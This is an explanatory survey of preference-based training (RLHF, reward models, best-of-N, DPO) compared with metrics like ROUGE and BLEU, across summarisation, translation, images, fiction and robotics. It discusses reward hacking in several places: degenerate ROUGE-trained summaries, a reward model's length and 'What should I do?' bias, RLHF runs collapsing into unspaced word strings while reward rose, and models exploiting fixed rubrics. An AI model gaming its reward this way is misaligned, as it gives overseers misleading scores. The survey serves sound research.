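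Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper limit. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws, which is usual for longer texts. They also showed that the winner outscores a single fresh draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 89% for N = 8. That limit applies to the reward model's scores, and people may prefer the winner less often.

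### What a reward model can use that ROUGE can't

The reward model takes the post as input together with the summary, so unlike ROUGE it can compare the summary with the original text.

The learned reward also needs no reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 posts with summaries good enough to imitate, but could use 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning because the quality of the summary by the post's author no longer mattered. The reward of Böhm and colleagues likewise takes only the article and the summary being scored as input.

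Comparisons let a model learn from bad outputs as well as good ones. A rejected summary can show that a made-up fact is worse than a harmless synonym, which a model can't learn just by imitating examples.

Finally, a reward model can score a summary above the reference, which an overlap metric can't do. The reference summaries score 0 on average, and a better summary can score 1 or 2.

None of this guarantees that a particular reward model will use the information well. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on pairs in which one summary was meant to be better. These are the results for the version with 6.7 billion parameters:

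| Better summary | Worse summary | Reward model chose the better one | People chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 97.2% | not tested |
| Version improved by a rater's small edit | Version before the edit | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Improved version, where the edit made it shorter | Version before the edit | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 75.5% | not tested |
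| Title of the post | Title repeated twice | 58.4% | not tested |

ROUGE barely changes when a summary reverses who did what, as in "the man bit the dog". The reward model's score also changed in response to small changes in meaning. When a rater corrected a summary about an unreturned crush from "I don't like her" to "I still like her", the score rose by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that a person would prefer the corrected version.

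Raters recognised most of the edits that made a summary both shorter and better, but the reward model did only moderately better than chance, so it had learned to favour length more than the raters did. On posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, a smaller version with 1.3 billion parameters gave summaries a higher score about two-thirds of the time when "What should I do?" was added. More than half of the training posts came from a forum about relationships, where that question usually belongs. The larger version made this mistake only a quarter of the time.

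### Is judging easier than producing?

RLHF relies on the assumption, stated in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. For example, many readers can tell that a story drags without being able to write a better one. If the assumption holds, people can train a model to do things they couldn't do themselves.

There is some evidence that language models match human preferences better when judging text than when writing it. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) compared the features that people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, favour in summaries. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 when GPT-4o judged summaries but only 0.16 when it wrote them.

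Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of learning from the human choices in Stiennon's summarisation data. They trained some models directly on the choices. For others, they first fitted a reward model to the same choices and then used it to rank new summaries for further training. The second method can't add any information about what people want, yet it raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points, with GPT-4o as the judge. They suggest that a rule for recognising good summaries is simpler than a method for writing them, and so easier to learn from limited data. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the writing model selected summaries about as well as one of equal size.

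Their explanation also predicts when the advantage will shrink or disappear. The advantage shrank to about one point for two-word summaries, which are hardly more complicated to write than to judge, and vanished when ROUGE-L was the measure of quality. Scoring by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows the reference can write it out. The experiments tested what models can learn, so they don't show that people judge well.

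The assumption that people can judge an answer more easily than produce one is weakest when checking takes a lot of work. A rater can check a summary of a Reddit post in a minute or two, but specialists took far longer to compare the professional work in *GDPval*. An answer without an explanation can be as hard to judge as to find, though *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argues that asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging easier than finding. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) assumes that people can't reliably supervise the hardest tasks, and it found that evaluators trained on easier problems remained useful on harder ones.

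*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a model can't improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good from bad. But in its own simulation of best-of-N, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality delivers half the improvement of a perfect judge, and the improvement keeps growing with N. The judge's errors in that simulation are random, however. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, training can teach the model to produce the outputs that the judge wrongly favors.

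### Raters who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 human choices between summaries, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did this 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they slightly preferred a plain copy of the source's first three sentences to the model's summaries.

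Copying has the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, against 8 and 19 for the supervised baseline. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Even so, the researchers didn't think accuracy explained why raters put copied sentences so far above human summaries. They suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copied text because that is quick, and described a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and what raters evaluated.

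When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time (chance is 25%). This gap was some warning that raters' judgements could be unreliable, but the system collected choices and retrained the reward model continuously, so a careless rater's choices could be used in training before anyone noticed.

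Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, instead collected comparisons in large batches and retrained between batches. New raters went through paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. After that, 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool so the team could measure agreement. Raters could ask questions in a chat room. The team dismissed the weakest raters. Raters spent thousands of hours producing the training data.

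On summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error (2 and 4 points) are too wide to show that raters were more reliable, but the raters had evidently learned the researchers' standard. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Much of their disagreement therefore came from points that one researcher had initially missed or weighed differently. Agreement fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same RLHF model.

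Some pairs remained difficult to judge. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law, and she also has trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary covered both problems but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

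The new model with 6.7 billion parameters copied slightly less from the posts than its supervised baseline, though the smaller one copied slightly more. Better raters may not fully explain the improvement, because reinforcement learning now started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues had tried this, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. Their raters still preferred the model that copied heavily to this one on 80% of posts and 74% of articles, so their judgements were still flawed.

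The 77% figure measures agreement with a small group of researchers, who defined a good summary by their own judgement. Stiennon and colleagues accept this for summaries but say it would probably be wrong for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. They recommend that people from the affected groups help define good behaviour for those tasks and work as raters.

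## Summarisation: training on preferences against training on ROUGE

Researchers trained summarisers by reinforcement learning on ROUGE for several years before they used human preferences as the reward. The procedure resembles RLHF, with ROUGE in place of the reward model. Comparing the two kinds of training shows whether ROUGE or human judgement is the better target.

### Training on ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one news summariser in three ways on CNN/Daily Mail articles and their highlights.

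- The imitation version learned to predict each next word of the reference.
- The ROUGE version started from the imitation version and then trained on ROUGE-L alone. For each article it wrote two summaries, one by always taking the most probable next word and one by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. If the random summary got the higher ROUGE-L score, training made it more likely. If it got the lower score, training made it less likely.
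- The mixed version trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives.

The team then hired raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. For each of 100 test articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
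| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE-1 by almost 3 points but lowered readability by 2.6. The most common fault was a string of broken sentences at the end of a summary, and the ROUGE formula doesn't require sentences to be complete. One test article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the start of a race in Bahrain. The ROUGE version's summary ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and a few stray words. It also has Button finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg, whereas in the reference summary Lewis Hamilton did. This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the summary from the imitation version and 44.0 for the one from the mixed version.

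ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. When Paulus and colleagues tried it, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed version, however, beat the imitation version both on ROUGE and with the raters. ROUGE can apparently be part of a useful training signal if something else keeps the text fluent. Here the imitation objective kept it fluent, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. But the human scores were only about 0.3 points higher, and the paper gives no margins of error.

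### Replacing ROUGE with a learned reward

Böhm and colleagues checked whether ROUGE distinguishes good summaries of an article from bad ones, using existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. The five were the reference summary and the outputs of four systems, including the imitation and mixed versions from Paulus and colleagues. Five crowdworkers had rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1.

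Item-level correlations with these ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.29 across versions of ROUGE, and reached at most 0.32 for BLEU. The team defined a good summary as one with an average rating of at least 0.5 that ranked in the top two of its group of five. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L classified as good, 39% met this definition, and these made up 43% of all the good summaries. Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower ratings.

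The team's best learned reward, which used no reference summary, reached a correlation of 0.51 on articles held out from its training. It was clearly better than ROUGE and identified 61% of the good summaries, but only 56% of the summaries it picked were good.

Böhm and colleagues then tested their learned reward in training. They used ExtAbsRL, a summariser that selects sentences from an article and then rewrites them. Its selector was originally trained with ROUGE as the reward. They retrained the selector on their learned reward and left the rewriter unchanged. Three people then rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3.

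| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating | Articles on which it got the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

The difference in ratings is statistically significant, but the test was small. Repetition may also explain part of the difference. Six summaries from the ROUGE-trained version were repetitive, compared with two from the other version, and a simple rule against repetition might have narrowed the gap.

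A second test compared three systems that only select sentences. Five people rated their summaries of 30 articles:

| System | Reward in training | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned from ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| ExtAbsRL, without rewriting | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |

People ranked the systems in the exact reverse of the ROUGE order. These systems differ in much more than their rewards, so the result is weaker evidence about training than the first test. NeuralTD also got a small bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, which alone make a strong summary of a news story. ExtAbsRL's summaries were the longest, at about 95 tokens against 83 to 86 for the others. Böhm and colleagues think this explains its high ROUGE score, because longer summaries in this range tend to score higher.

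### RLHF on Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used far more human judgements and far bigger models. Their two RLHF models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained their supervised baselines on Reddit users' own summaries, each 24 to 48 tokens long.

Raters compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries, which users had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for the smaller RLHF model, about 70% for the larger RLHF model, and 43% for a supervised model ten times the size of the smaller one. A score of 50% would mean that raters liked the model's summaries as much as the references, so they judged both RLHF models' summaries better than the users' and the supervised model's slightly worse than those it was trained to imitate.

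The RLHF models also beat the supervised baselines on all four 7-point ratings: coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The largest gain was in coverage. Coherence had the least room for improvement because every model already scored highly on it. The larger RLHF model scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

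The RLHF model's better coverage shows in its summary of a post by an 18-year-old who has been out with a girl three times and can't tell whether they are a couple. The supervised model's summary did little more than repeat the post's title, that he doesn't "know how to read this relationship". A rater gave it 7 for accuracy but 2 for coverage and 2 overall. The RLHF model's summary included the three dates, his sense that she isn't interested in a conventional relationship, and his question about whether to ask her, and it got 7 on every scale. ROUGE-1 recall can also detect an omission this large, since the RLHF summary contains 13 of the reference's 30 words and the supervised summary contains 5.

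The team then gave the Reddit models news articles to summarise, without any further training. These are the average ratings for models with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Summaries | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, shown some example summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
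| News references | 314 | 5.54 |

Training the model to imitate Reddit summaries did not improve its summaries of news articles. RLHF on Reddit data made it almost as good at summarising news as a model trained on news, even though its summaries were little more than half as long. This suggests that the model learned something general about summarising from the human comparisons, as well as Reddit's conventions.

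Stiennon and colleagues expect that the RLHF model would have scored higher with longer summaries, because its ratings rose by 0.87 points for every 100 extra characters. That is plausible up to a point, but most of its news summaries were within 30 characters of the average length, so we can't tell from the data how good a 300-character summary would be. The news references were also weak, so coming close to them is a modest achievement.

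### Choosing summaries by ROUGE or by reward model

These results show that RLHF beats imitation, but not that a reward model is a better target than ROUGE, because no model in the Reddit experiment was trained on ROUGE. The researchers compared the two targets separately, using best-of-N sampling.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" compared ROUGE with a reward model using best-of-N sampling. It sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline and kept the one that either ROUGE or the reward model scored highest. Raters then compared that summary with the reference. The candidates always came from the same model, so only the scoring method differed. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, so it is fair to methods with very different scales. With reinforcement learning, a poor result for ROUGE could have come from badly chosen training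 settings.

As N grew, the share of summaries that raters preferred to the reference peaked sooner for ROUGE than for the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. All three reward models tested beat ROUGE, including an early one trained on about three-quarters as much data. Optimising any of these scores too far eventually makes summaries worse.

ROUGE did worse than the reward models even though it used the reference summary, which they did not have. But a copy of the reference would get the best possible ROUGE score, and evaluators would choose that copy over the reference only half the time.

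### Agreement with raters on single pairs

The researchers also measured how often automatic judges chose the same summary as a human rater. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model at the same settings, so a judge could not score higher just by favouring the better model. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which show the likely size of the sampling error.

| Judge | Supervised, 1.3B | Supervised, 6.7B | RLHF, 6.7B |
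|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 68.6% (±1.7) | 70.8% (±2.6) | 60.4% (±5.9) |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 70.8% (±1.8) | 69.7% (±1.1) | 62.3% (±2.1) |
| ROUGE | 57.7% (±1.3) | 56.9% (±0.6) | 49.9% (±2.1) |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% (±1.3) | 56.9% (±0.6) | 55.8% (±2.2) |
| Choosing the one that copies more | 58.0% (±1.2) | 56.4% (±0.6) | 52.7% (±2.1) |

The reward model agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did. A majority vote of several raters agreed with another rater more often than either did, on 74.4% of pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model.

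ROUGE predicted raters' preferences no better than the simple rule of always choosing the longer summary. The two tied on the larger supervised model's summaries. On news, ROUGE agreed with raters 55.2% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the length rule and 66.5% for the reward model, which had not trained on any news. On the RLHF model's summaries, ROUGE predicted raters' choices no better than chance.

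Raters also agreed with one another less often on the RLHF model's summaries, though the estimate of 60.4% is too imprecise to prove that agreement fell. But the researchers also agreed with each other least on pairs of this kind, which every judge should find harder.

ROUGE's agreement with raters seems to have fallen proportionally more than the reward model's or another rater's. Between the first column and the last, the other rater's agreement fell from 18.6 points above chance to 10.4, and the reward model's from 20.8 to 12.3, so each kept a little under 60% of its lead over chance. If ROUGE had kept the same share, it would have agreed with raters on about 54% of pairs. Its actual figure is about two standard errors below that, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The reward model also faced a harder test than ROUGE in the last column, because training had already pushed all of those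 summaries towards high reward-model scores.

ROUGE was also unreliable for comparing whole models. On Reddit, its ranking of the RLHF and supervised models depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable word, the RLHF models scored slightly lower than the supervised ones. The human evaluations used the same temperature, and raters clearly preferred the RLHF models. At higher temperatures, the RLHF models had the higher ROUGE scores.

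On news, ROUGE correctly ranked the RLHF models above the supervised Reddit models. It also ranked the supervised news models far above both, although raters saw little difference between the larger news model and the larger RLHF model.

### Length, raters and references

The RLHF models wrote longer summaries than the reference summaries. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted raters' choices from which models had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal in the formula gives an estimate of how often raters would prefer each model's summaries at the same length.

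Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the RLHF model and the supervised baseline at 6.7 billion parameters. After correcting for length, raters would still prefer the RLHF model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. The RLHF model also beat the supervised baseline at every summary length. The correction may be a little harsh, because including another relevant fact when there is room is part of summarising well.

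The raters who judged the finished models came from the same pool as those who supplied the training comparisons, so any mistaken preferences they shared could have raised the scores. The researchers' own judgements offer only a partial check, because the researchers had trained the raters to share their standards. On the smaller supervised model's summaries, the reward model agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, compared with 59% for ROUGE.

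*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) provides a later and better check on the same Reddit task. A separate group of people preferred an RLHF model's summaries to a supervised baseline's 73% of the time and to the reference summaries 80% of the time. The RLHF model still beat the baseline after a correction for length. When evaluators compared the RLHF model directly with one trained on a language model's preferences instead of people's, each won half the time. The gain from preference training is therefore real, but on this task the preferences didn't have to come from people.

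*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the whole procedure with open models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using the original comparisons. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judged the results and preferred the best large model's summaries to the references nearly 80% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the human ones, since GPT-3.5 may favour longer summaries more than people do. The RLHF models still beat the supervised ones among summaries of similar length.

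The replication also shows that RLHF can fail on this task. In two of the four training runs with the smallest model, the model moved very far from the supervised baseline and learned to produce strings of words without spaces. Reward rose in both runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time.

The poor quality of the references weakens the case against ROUGE. Each Reddit post had only one reference summary, which an ordinary user wrote at the end of the post with no instructions on what a good summary should contain. Raters gave fewer than a quarter of these references full marks. The experiment shows that ROUGE is a poor guide to quality when it relies on one casual reference. It did not test how well ROUGE would do with several careful ones.

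ROUGE does not always rank these models wrongly. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) compared five ways of training Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, and scored the results on the same summarisation task with ROUGE and with GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. The two sets of scores agreed on how the methods compared, and GPT-4 generally scored RLHF above supervised training. However, the study compared whole systems, where ROUGE has usually done better than on single summaries, and it relied on GPT-4's judgement instead of people's.

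### The missing baseline

The largest weakness of the original experiment is its supervised baseline. Trained raters spent thousands of hours on comparisons for the RLHF models, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. Some of RLHF's advantage could therefore come from better data instead of a better method. In a fair test, trained people would spend the same number of hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they couldn't afford it.

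The comparison was also slightly uneven because the team mistakenly trained the supervised Reddit models at a lower numerical precision than the RLHF models, and noticed too late. They estimate that fixing this would have helped less than making the supervised models 20% larger, which is too little to explain how an RLHF model beat a supervised one ten times its size.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) came closer to a fair test. They trained newer open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a fixed number of examples and varied the split between summaries to imitate and comparisons. The summaries came from the Reddit users and the comparisons from the original RLHF project. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the writing model itself, without a reward model, to make the chosen summaries more likely relative to the rejected ones.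 GPT-4o compared the models' summaries of 500 posts with the references.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, imitation alone worked best. With more, the best results came from imitation followed by preference training, usually with most of the examples being comparisons. One result is especially telling:

| Total examples | Summaries to imitate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
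| 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

These two mixtures produced about equally good summarisers, so the larger one's 13,750 extra summaries and 1,250 extra comparisons brought no clear benefit. Dropping imitation also gave worse results, so comparisons worked best alongside it.

Counting examples is only a rough way to equalise effort. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to write an example and $0.67 to judge a pair. At those prices the two kinds of data cost roughly the same, and comparisons still seem better value once a model has learned the basics.

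But the models were still trained to imitate Reddit users' own summaries, and more of these may only have taught them the same casual style. Training on summaries by skilled writers working to the raters' standard might have worked much better, but neither team tested that.

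## Preference training on other open-ended tasks

Summarising a Reddit post suits RLHF unusually well, because the output is short and easy to check against its source. Researchers have also tried preference training on robot movement, general instructions, long answers, translation, images and fiction. People usually preferred the trained models' outputs on these tasks too. But several of these projects replaced human feedback with a learned metric or a model judge, and few compared preference training with an alternative given the same resources.

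### Movement

Some behaviour, such as a good backflip, is easy to recognise but very hard to define in code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgements to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from those choices while Hopper learned to maximise the model's predicted reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

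The backflip experiment had no baseline, and the researchers supplied the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it. Tasks with a known score gave firmer evidence. The researchers hid the score from the learning system, trained it on people's comparisons, and then used the score to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on about 700 comparisons came close to matching training on the true score.

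Training on human preferences gave mixed results across seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons for each game. In the racing game Enduro, the algorithm did better when trained on human feedback than on the real score. Raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the algorithm trained on the score rarely passed one by chance and so had little to learn from. In Q*bert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

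Since the hidden scores are a ground truth, raters' tastes can't explain the improvement on these tasks. The team also found that comparisons have to continue during training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. This happened even though a program with access to the true score was making the comparisons.

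### Instructions and conversation

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied RLHF to whatever customers asked OpenAI's models to do. The resulting system, InstructGPT, was an immediate forerunner of ChatGPT. Generating text made up 46% of the requests, brainstorming 11% and summarisation only 4%. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained supervised baselines to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A contractor who ranks nine outputs produces 36 pairwise comparisons after reading the prompt once.

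The study's best-known result is that raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT had also learned from contractors' example answers, while GPT-3 had only learned to predict text from the internet. At equal size, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to imitate. The fairest comparison is with the supervised baseline of the same size, over which raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time.

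New raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of particular raters. But the new raters came from the same hiring firms as the original ones, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

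Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0. Such collections favour tasks that automatic metrics can score easily. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

Most of the gap in these figures seems to come from the choice of training examples rather than from using preferences instead of metrics, because the supervised baseline, which had no preference training, also beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and the T0 model about 73%. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, and open-ended generation and brainstorming about 57%, so a model trained on tasks that are easy to score gets little training in most of what customers want.

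Anthropic ran a similar project on conversation, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to models with up to 52 billion parameters and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. They mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A reward model trained on only one of the two sets of choices did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is often harmless but unhelpful, but a reward model trained on both sets could predict both kinds of choice.

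Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to a 52-billion-parameter model trained to act as if it had been given a prompt describing a helpful assistant. They also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, even though the model had not learned by imitating these writers. Bai and colleagues warn that the comparison with writers may not represent real-world tasks.

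*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports a similar gain for a much smaller open model, Alpaca-7B, after three rounds of preference training. Its helpfulness score on the Elo scale used to rate chess players rose by 364 points when people judged and by 245 when GPT-4 judged. Under the usual Elo formula, those gains correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80% over the original model.

### Long answers

Longer answers are harder to judge because a rater may not know whether they are true. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and quote its sources, so that raters could check claims against the quoted passages. The questions came mostly from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A supervised baseline learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations of the task. Raters then compared pairs of model answers, and the reward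 model learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons.

Raters preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the baseline's 58% of the time, a modest gain. They preferred best-of-64's answers to the baseline's 68% of the time. But best-of-64 makes 64 attempts at each question and can visit many more websites, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A model trained only to imitate the demonstrators would not normally get above 50%, although it might if it avoided their occasional mistakes.

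A separate group of raters, given only minimal instructions, preferred the best-of-64 answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues removed the model's citations for this test. They give the result less weight because many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers and the difference in style may have revealed which answer was the model's.

### Translation

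In translation, as in summarisation, researchers first tried using an overlap metric as the reward. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an English–French system that first learned to imitate human translations and then trained on sentence-level BLEU scores. People fluent in both languages rated 500 sentences from 0 to 6:

| System | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
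| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Google's system, imitation only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Google's system, then trained on BLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Switching from the older system to Google's raised ratings by about 0.18 for each BLEU point. At that rate, training on BLEU should have added another 0.14, but ratings didn't rise. The researchers suggest that 500 sentences may be too few, that the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value. They doubted BLEU training enough to leave it out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

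Rewarding a learned metric can lower BLEU while producing translations that people judge to be better. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used the learned metric BLEURT as the reward. BLEU fell from 30.2 to 28.9 for German–English and from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese–English, but crowdworkers in blind comparisons found that the new translations left out less of the meaning. This improvement was uneven, and the test used only 50 comparisons for each pair of models on each dataset.

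In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) started from an NVIDIA model that translates English into 30 languages and used a learned metric to make the comparisons.

1. The model wrote 65 translations of each of 8,000 sentences, in one of five languages.
2. CometKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference, scored them. The top translation became the chosen one, and a randomly drawn translation with a lower score became the rejected one.
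3. The team used DPO to train the model on these pairs.
4. The team repeated the process with new sentences, for five rounds in total.

Scores on three learned metrics rose in all 30 languages, although a rise would be expected on one of them, CometKiwi, because the training targeted it. The human evidence covers Japanese and Lithuanian, which the preference training had not included. Professional translators marked errors in 100 segments for each language, giving more weight to serious ones. The average error score fell from 6.3 to 5.2 for Japanese and from 6.4 to 5.0 for Lithuanian. Average BLEU across the 30 languages also rose, from 34.2 to 35.3 on one test set, so in this case an overlap metric would have detected the improvement.

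### Images

The standard statistical metric for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of numbers. FID then compares the generated images with a set of real ones, using the mean (μ) and covariance (Σ) of these numbers in each set:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID is better. FID measures how closely a generator's images, as a group, resemble real ones. It doesn't take the user's request as an input, so swapping the images for "a dog" and "a cat" would leave the score unchanged. It also doesn't score single images, so it has no agreement rate with people's choices between two images and can't directly replace a reward model that scores each image.

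Image reward models vary widely in how well they predict such choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares several on HPDv3, a test set of 14,400 human comparisons. ImageReward matched the human choice in 58.6% of them, PickScore in 65.6% and HPSv3 in 76.9%. However, HPSv3 comes from the same project as the test set, and its agreement was only 60.2% on a different set of comparisons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as a judge, reached 76.6% on HPDv3, and 78.3% with a rubric that a model had derived from human comparisons.

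The researchers then used a rubric-guided judge to train FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. The generator's score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval and from 83.8 to 85.8 on DPG-Bench. Both benchmarks automatically check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. The gains show that the generator followed prompts more closely, but not whether people would like its images more.

### Fiction

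In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write better short stories without collecting human preferences. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character development, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The team added a criterion every 100 training steps because models tend to learn to exploit a fixed rubric. The newest criterion counted for half the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half.

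Three professional raters then compared 500 pairs of stories each, in random order, and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three made the same choice on 70.8% of comparisons, so any two of them agreed about 80% of the time on average, which is high for such a subjective task.

The result shows that comparisons can provide a useful training signal for fiction. It isn't a test of RLHF, because the training didn't use people's preferences and the human raters saw no stories from a model trained on human preferences. People still had some influence, since the team wrote the criteria and Qwen3-4B had already been through instruction training, so its judgements may partly reflect earlier human feedback. The experiment doesn't establish whether replacing human judges with this method would work better than RLHF, worse, or equally well.

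People also didn't compare the changing rubric with a fixed one. GPT-5.2 did, and it chose the stories from the changing rubric 71.4% of the time. But model judges can differ a lot on fiction. On another writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model over the original 69.3% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so only 59.2% of the time.

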